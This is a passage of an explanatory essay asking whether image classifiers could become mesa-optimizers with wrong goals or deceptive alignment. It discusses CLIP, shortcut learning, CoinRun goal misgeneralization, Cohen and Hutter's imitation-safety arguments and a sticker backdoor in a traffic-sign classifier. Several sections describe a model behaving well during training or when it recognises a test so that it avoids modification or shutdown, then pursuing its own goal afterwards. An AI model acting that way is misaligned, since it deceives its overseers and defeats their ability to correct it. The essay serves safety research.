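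Hubinger and colleagues add that modelling humans might help even with tasks that are not about humans, if humans produced the data. The people who labelled ImageNet had habits and made mistakes, and a network could lower its loss slightly by imitating them. But an annotator who confuses two breeds of terrier isn't pursuing a complicated plan, so image labels, unlike captions, give the network little optimization to model.

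### From labels to captions to conversation

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images with text that people had published alongside them. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Training takes a large batch of images and their texts and asks which belong together. For image i in a batch of n, the loss is

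$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(I_i\cdot T_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(I_i\cdot T_j/\tau)},$$

where I_i and T_j are the lists for image i and text j, and τ controls how strongly small differences count. A matching loss goes from texts to images. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the texts in the batch as the labels. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each possible label, and CLIP picks the closest. It equalled the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's labelled images.

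A caption can mention things that an object label would not, such as why a crowd is celebrating or what a politician hopes to gain from a handshake. People also write captions for their own reasons, perhaps to sell a car or to make a joke. Some knowledge of people therefore helps a model match captions to images. Goh and colleagues (2021) found a unit in CLIP that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. They also found that sticking a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as an iPod.

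Neither finding is evidence that CLIP plans or searches. Its image network processes each picture without access to the text, and it only has to produce a description that will match the right caption. Information about what people care about helps with this, but a detailed prediction of what they will do next rarely would.

General multimodal models, which take pictures and text and reply in text, are much further from a plain classifier. LLaVA (2023), an early one, connected CLIP's image network to an existing language model. Someone who uploads an X-ray to such a model and asks "Is this bone broken?" is still using it as a two-label classifier.

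| | Object labels | Captions (CLIP) | General multimodal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people contributed to training | A choice from a fixed list | Short texts written for many purposes | Books, code, conversations and ratings of answers |
| How users define the labels | They can't change them | With a phrase for each label | With instructions or example pictures |
| Reward for modelling people | Very small | Some | Large |
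| Further training by reinforcement learning | No | No | Often |

"Image classification alone" fully describes only the first column. CLIP has the form of a classifier, but its training data contain a great deal of human writing. With a multimodal model, the phrase describes the user's request, not what the developers trained. Restricting the reply to "yes" or "no" limits what the model can do with that reply, but it doesn't remove anything the model learned from other tasks, including any planning it does when it writes text. The same is true if a developer gives a general model a new final layer with ten labels and sells it as a classifier.

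To tell whether a classifier is really narrow, an inspector would therefore need to know where its parameters came from as well as which labels it uses.

### Keeping tasks narrow on purpose

If varied tasks and human data make mesa-optimizers more likely, developers could avoid both. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting tasks as one option. They cite Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that AI could develop as a collection of separate services rather than a single general agent. One service might read scans, another translate letters and a third design circuits. Together they could cover everything a general system does.

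Splitting tasks into separate services would lose much of what a model can learn from one task that helps with another. CLIP's results on ImageNet suggest that this loss would be large, since a broadly trained model matched a specialist on the specialist's own test. Some services would also need broad training. A good translation service has to understand what people mean and want, so it would learn from much the same text as a general language model. The plan offers the most protection for services that resemble image classification and the least for those that deal with people.

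Hubinger described a different restriction, called STEM AI, in a 2020 overview of proposals for safe advanced AI. Developers would train a powerful model only on science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it was not modelling anything else. Manipulating people would be much harder for a model that had learned nothing about them. But the model would be useless for work that depends on understanding people, such as teaching or negotiation. Developers would also have to keep traces of human authors out of its data.

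STEM AI removes human behaviour from the data but keeps hard problems, which may favour search more than anything else does. Proving a theorem, like choosing a chess move, involves looking for a sequence of steps that works. A STEM model could therefore be more likely than an image classifier to learn to search, even if it was less able to use that search against anyone.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has proposed microscope AI, in which developers would train a model to make predictions but never deploy it. Researchers would study what the model had learned, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions. As Hubinger presented the idea, researchers would also check that the model was not performing any optimization.

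Image classifiers have already provided small examples. In 2019, Olah and colleagues published an "activation atlas", a map of the features a classifier had learned to detect. They noticed from the map that the classifier associated great white sharks with something like the stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the classifier changed its answer to "great white shark".

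Interpretability tools would have to improve enormously before people could extract a new scientific theory in this way, and they would still need time to understand it and act on it. A hospital might learn from such a microscope which details in a scan predict a disease, but its doctors would have to look for those details themselves. The classifier would no longer give them an answer about each new patient, which is the main thing they wanted from it.

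## Whether a classifier could pursue a wrong goal or deceive

A classifier can mistake a grey whale for a great white shark because someone has pasted a baseball onto the picture. It does not need an internal search to make that mistake, and most known classifier failures are of this kind. A wrong goal would be a different problem, because a system with a wrong goal stays competent while it does the wrong thing.

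### Rules that work until the background changes

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under different conditions. For example, a network may reliably recognize cows in fields but miss a cow on a beach, because grass was a good sign of a cow in its training pictures. Another may label an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep".

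A small network trained to tell stars from moons learned the wrong rule. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate them: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere.

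An i.i.d. test set could not have revealed this, because all three rules give the right answers on pictures with the original arrangement. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets don't remove the problem, since they usually contain many shortcuts too.

Recent models still pick up information from backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on images that contained only the background. All 35 named the missing object more often than chance (0.1% for one guess, 0.5% for five). This shows that backgrounds carry information about the label, but not how much a model relies on them when the object is visible.

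*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) varied the backgrounds of 33,000 images and tested several versions of CLIP. The same classes tended to do badly in every version, which suggests that the data is the main cause. CLIP's broad training seems to help somewhat. According to *From What to How* (2025), CLIP resists misleading associations better than simple classifiers trained on its image descriptions, though it does worse with ambiguous labels such as "crane".

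Some failures in unusual settings, however, have causes other than the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) examined CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs designed to expose reliance on backgrounds. CLIP models did worse on the harder half of the set even after researchers removed the backgrounds.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced a similar failure in an agent that acts. CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. Then they moved the coin to random places.

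The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles and enemies, so it had kept its skills and only its target was wrong. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* and contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. It was apparently getting the coin only by chance. *CoinRun* (2023) reached a similar conclusion. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the standard trained agent did only 3.63% better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

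More varied training largely solved the problem. In the original study, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough.

The agent also had a second output that estimated its future reward. This estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it reached the wall. It therefore wasn't choosing actions to maximize this estimate, much as Leela doesn't always choose the move that its own evaluation rates highest.

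Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent could run right and jump over obstacles using heuristics alone. The CoinRun results show that a trained system can competently pursue the wrong target, but not that it searches for ways to reach it.

### Whether a mislabelled picture can show a wrong goal

On AXRP, Hubinger used an example much like the red doors to distinguish robust capabilities from robust objectives. A model learns to solve mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. If it gets lost, its capability was not robust. If it navigates skilfully to the arrow instead of the exit, its capability was robust but its objective was not.

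The distinction between failures of capability and failures of goals is harder to apply to a classifier. When a network labels a cow on a beach "boat", it may have failed to recognize the cow or succeeded at recognizing something else. Langosco and colleagues think the two kinds of failure are difficult to separate in supervised learning, whereas in reinforcement learning they roughly correspond to misunderstanding the environment and misunderstanding the reward.

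Shah and colleagues are more willing to attribute goals to classifiers. They count any non-trivial task that a model performs nearly optimally in the new setting as a goal, whether or not the model represents it internally. For example, one classifier's training pictures of wolves all contained snow. It labelled an animal "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" otherwise, so they describe its goal as detecting snow. They apply the same interpretation to a skin-cancer classifier that responded to rulers.

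A well-chosen set of pictures can help settle which description is right, though a single mistake can't. If half the wolves and half the huskies in a test set are standing on snow, a perfect snow detector will be right 50% of the time, just like a network that guesses. If all the wolves are on grass and all the huskies are on snow, the snow detector will be wrong every time, while guessing will still be right 50% of the time. A score of zero is therefore strong evidence that the network is competently detecting something.

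Shah and colleagues also require the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training would make it perform well. A wolf classifier that relies on snow would meet this requirement only if it had also learned to recognize wolves.

Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal test, which compares two explanations of a series of actions τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

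The first is the probability that an agent would produce those actions, averaged over the possible goals R. The second is the probability that a "device" would produce them, averaged over the possible fixed rules d for responding to observations. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule is in advance. If the first probability is higher and the reward is low, the test classifies the behavior as goal misgeneralization.

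In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that paths leading reliably to the wrong square came from an agent, and below 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. But the devices in that experiment could observe only what was directly in front of them, so they couldn't steer toward a distant square. A classifier receives the whole image and gives one answer. If a device could also use the whole image, some fixed rule would reproduce everything the classifier does, and assuming a goal would explain little more.

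A set of mislabelled pictures can show that a classifier competently detects the wrong thing, which is enough for Shah and colleagues to say it has a wrong goal. Whether it has a mesa-objective depends on its internal computation, which the pictures don't reveal.

### Which wrong goals are likely

Suppose a classifier did search among its labels for the one that scored best on some internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect that objective to be a proxy, something that only tends to accompany the right answer. One reason is that the proxy and the intended goal may be indistinguishable in the training data. In their example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on, so a model that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes light.

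Proxy objectives can take less computation and be shorter to describe, especially when they concern something the model can observe directly, just as animals feel pain directly. A classifier that uses search would therefore be more likely to look for the label that best fits the texture of an animal's fur than to have an objective about its own training.

Limits on computation make search less likely, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that they also make any mesa-optimizer that does arise more likely to use proxies that take little computation. A classifier with a fixed number of layers might be especially likely to use such a proxy.

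In an online discussion, one participant was more optimistic about categories that people easily form on their own. Someone shown five pictures of trees can usually pick out the trees in another set. The participant argued that if many learning systems form much the same category, a mesa-optimizer is less likely to learn a crude approximation of it. This is encouraging for image labels, although even with a natural category like "cow", a network can learn to rely partly on grass.

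Another participant replied that the argument works only against proxies. A deceptive model would also learn the right category, but as a fact about what training rewards and not as its own goal. Shah and colleagues describe the same difficulty with two imaginary systems, one that does what its designers intended and one that behaves well only because it knows people would otherwise shut it down. Both behave identically in training, so we could not use a perfect score to tell them apart. Any reassurance about a classifier therefore has to come from what deception would require.

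### A goal that extends beyond the next update

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deceptive alignment with a robot in a small grid. The base objective rewards it for going to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can modify it only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training will change its goal to A, so it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it will reach B three times. A robot that understood this would go to A until training ended.

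"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that a mesa-optimizer can be deceptive only if its objective extends across parameter updates. A classifier that searches for the label that best fits the current picture has no such objective, because later pictures don't affect how well it does. A classifier that aimed to label as many pictures "cat" as possible over its lifetime would have one, and would need to represent pictures it had not yet received and the later versions of itself that would label them.

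Training on separate photographs gives a classifier little basis for an objective that extends to later pictures, because concern for those pictures cannot reduce the loss on the current one. Hubinger and colleagues think such objectives are most plausible when the training setup encourages them, for example by letting actions have permanent consequences across episodes. Selecting among deployed classifiers by their results could create hidden incentives of this kind, but ordinary training on a fixed dataset does not.

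A wrong goal limited to the current picture would cause errors during training. A classifier that preferred the answer "cat", for example, would label dogs "cat", and gradient descent would correct it. A wrong goal of this kind could survive only if it usually led to the right answers, as a shortcut does.

Training would not necessarily remove a long-term goal that had no effect on a classifier's answers. If the goal did affect them, the classifier would probably be less accurate. Gradient descent changes a network gradually, and a network with only part of what deception requires would do no better in training, so gradient descent would be unlikely to produce the rest.

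### Knowledge of the selection process

A deceptive model must also represent that something is selecting it for a particular objective. According to Hubinger and colleagues, it doesn't need information about gradient descent, but it must have some model of the pressure on it. A classifier would need to represent something like "wrong labels will cause changes to me". It would probably represent which labels were right, since it needs that to classify well, but it could do so without representing any consequences for itself.

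Hubinger and colleagues suggest several possible sources of such knowledge. One is training, which can build in useful information about the tasks a model is likely to face. A classifier may learn how common each label is, or which dog breeds annotators tend to confuse. This helps it predict labels, even if it has learned nothing about why people collected them.

A model could also learn about its own situation from its input. For example, a system that forecasts technology stocks might work out its situation from the data it receives about current AI. Pictures of dogs and trucks contain no comparable information. A photograph might show an open page of a machine learning textbook, but the network only has to recognize a book, so training does not reward reading the page. General multimodal models would start with much more of this knowledge because their training data includes text about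 how models are trained.

A very advanced system might instead infer its situation from the particular tasks it receives, or from how well suited it is to them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this could require a much more capable mesa-optimizer. A network that only names objects would get no reward for that kind of reasoning.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish two ways a model can learn the base objective. Training can adjust the model's own goal toward it, or the model can learn about it as a fact while keeping a different goal. The second outcome is the dangerous one, and information in the model's input can lead to it. A plain classifier's input contains almost no information about the base objective, so the classifier learns nearly everything about correct labels through changes to its parameters. They note that even information learned this way might not become part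 of the model's goal, so deception is less likely but still possible.

### The expectation that training will end

Finally, the mesa-optimizer must expect the threat of modification to go away, since otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting. Even a mistaken belief that training was about to end would meet this condition.

To act on this expectation, a classifier would need a way to tell that training was over. Pictures taken after deployment might show newer cars or come from a different camera. A network could easily detect such differences, but it would also have to connect them with the end of training. All its training examples came from before that point, so making this connection could never have lowered its loss.

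Hubinger and colleagues agree that a model is unlikely to discover by exploration that the threat of modification can disappear. They suggest it could reason its way to this conclusion if it knew about the training process. They also consider it plausible that a model might generally expect that any pattern could eventually stop. But that expectation would matter only if the model already represented the selection process as one of those patterns.

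Each of these conditions is logically possible for an image classifier, but training on labelled photographs doesn't reward any of them, and the photographs contain little of the information that the last two require.

### The case that imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter make a broader argument about supervised learning. They consider whether an advanced system that learns to imitate people could cause human extinction. Imitating people is a much harder task than labelling pictures. The paper is undated but cites work from as late as 2023.

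They first observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. A system that did so and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should imitate people well. They therefore think that anyone who predicts such a disaster needs a very careful argument.

This reasoning assumes that a model that imitates well in training will continue to do so afterwards, which deceptive alignment calls into question. Cohen and Hutter don't base their case on it. They also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, including the malign prior argument and the argument from deceptive alignment.

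One of the six comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. Accurate prediction may require deciding where to direct attention, and a system might need an internal goal to do this well. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so the part of the system that makes these decisions might try to take control of the world to predict better.

Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would need a model of what its choices affect. In the simplest such model, they affect only the calculation that produces the current prediction. A model in which they also affect the outside world through the computer would be more complicated, and nothing in the part's experience would support the extra detail. This answer seems even stronger for an image classifier, which can select where to look in a picture without any model of computers, while their imitator has to model much of the world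 to predict people.

Three of the other arguments depend on a model learning from human behaviour:

- The AI researcher David Krueger suggested that a model might find it simpler to represent people as pursuing a goal perfectly, and then do so itself. Cohen and Hutter reply that real human behaviour is easy to distinguish from perfect pursuit of a goal.
- Gwern Branwen imagined a model that came to treat its own output as the story of an AI taking over the world. They answer that human authors can write such stories without knowing how to carry out the plan.
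- Yudkowsky also argued that the planner a model needs to simulate people might make plans of its own, a worry much like the one Hubinger and colleagues raised about predicting people. Cohen and Hutter point out that a plan inside a computer does nothing until something carries it out.

Image labels contain very little human planning for a network to imitate, so these arguments are weak when applied to a plain classifier, even if Cohen and Hutter's replies are wrong. Branwen thought his scenario was plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

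### Whether training would remove a deceptive part

Cohen and Hutter give two main replies to the argument from deceptive alignment. The first is that a goal-directed part of a network has no reason to believe that its world lasts beyond the next parameter update. It is useful only until it has helped produce an accurate output. It also doesn't need a belief about what "it" is, because an agent can choose well if it knows the consequences of each option.

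Cohen and Hutter's second reply concerns gradient descent. A deceptive imitator must contain one part that works out what a human would do and another that decides whether to use the answer. During training, the deciding part always approves. They say this job is trivial, so training should replace the part with something simpler or use its parameters for something more helpful. They also think that a part whose only good option is to approve could not control how training changed it.

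A deceptive classifier would have one part that recognizes a dog in a picture and another that determines whether the classifier outputs that label. The second part would use parameters that could otherwise help distinguish breeds that are hard to tell apart.

Hubinger and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from much the same fact. Once a deceptive model fully cooperates with training, its real goal has almost no effect on its outputs, so training does little to change that goal. They expect the goal to stop changing, except through random drift and any pressure toward simpler or faster models.

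The disagreement is therefore partly about how strongly training removes parts of a network that do nothing useful, which neither paper measures. The pressure to remove them could be considerable if developers penalize large parameters or the network is barely big enough for its task, but weak in a very large network that already labels nearly every training picture correctly.

Cohen and Hutter say that their second reply is "not a knockdown argument", and that it is more complicated if the same parameters both perform the task and decide whether to deceive. They compare this case to a network that learns to identify subjects in images and artists in audio files. If it stops receiving audio files, its ability to identify artists will fade as training improves its work on images. They expect the ability to decide whether to deceive to fade in the same way.

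They also object that Hubinger and colleagues' examples of deceptive alignment come from reinforcement learning, and so don't show that it could happen in imitation learning. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites those examples as evidence about classifiers. But the lack of an example doesn't show that deceptive alignment is impossible there, and Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that it might happen.

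### What harm one label could do

A classifier with 1,000 labels can only respond to a picture with one of those labels. If it sorts a family's holiday photographs, the worst it can do is sort them badly, whatever its goal is. It could carry out a plan only through the labels it outputs, and it keeps no memory between pictures to track the plan's progress.

Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than a loss of capability, because an agent can use its skills to reach very bad states. For example, the CoinRun agent can run a long way in the wrong direction. A classifier labelling separate pictures does not move from one state to another, so it cannot reach bad states this way.

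A classifier's errors are more dangerous when its labels trigger actions. A "pedestrian" label might make a car brake, and a "healthy" label might send a patient home. The network still produces only a label, but because other systems and people act on it, a classifier that relies on a shortcut can kill someone, just as one with a wrong goal can.

A classifier with a goal could choose when to be wrong. Suppose a safety system labels a million pictures, of which 1,000 show an emergency, and gets 1% wrong. If the 10,000 mistakes are spread at random, about ten will fall on emergencies. A classifier that chose its mistakes to do the most damage could mislabel all 1,000 emergencies and still be 99% accurate. To do so, it would have to represent what happens after it gives an answer, and training on ordinary labels does not reward this.

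Shortcuts can also concentrate a classifier's mistakes in certain conditions. If a pedestrian detector relied on daylight, most of its errors might come at night, when drivers needed it most. A test with enough nighttime pictures would reveal this, whereas a deceptive model might behave well whenever it recognized a test.

On AXRP, Hubinger said the real problem is mistakes that people cannot recover from. Developers can withdraw a faulty photo sorter and train another. They would have less chance to correct a classifier that could launch a weapon or shut down a power grid without a person checking. The danger in those cases would come mainly from the systems its designers had connected it to.

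### Attacks that need no mesa-optimizer

People can also deliberately make a classifier fail. In an adversarial attack, the attacker searches for a slight change to the picture that causes an error. The network only has to be sensitive to that change for the attack to work, and it doesn't need to do any search of its own.

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants during training. In 2017, Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on data that included stop signs that had a small sticker and were labeled as speed-limit signs. The classifier learned to misread stop signs with the sticker but handled ordinary signs well, so a test without stickers would not have exposed the backdoor. This resembles deceptive alignment from the outside, but the network only needed to learn to recognize a sticker.
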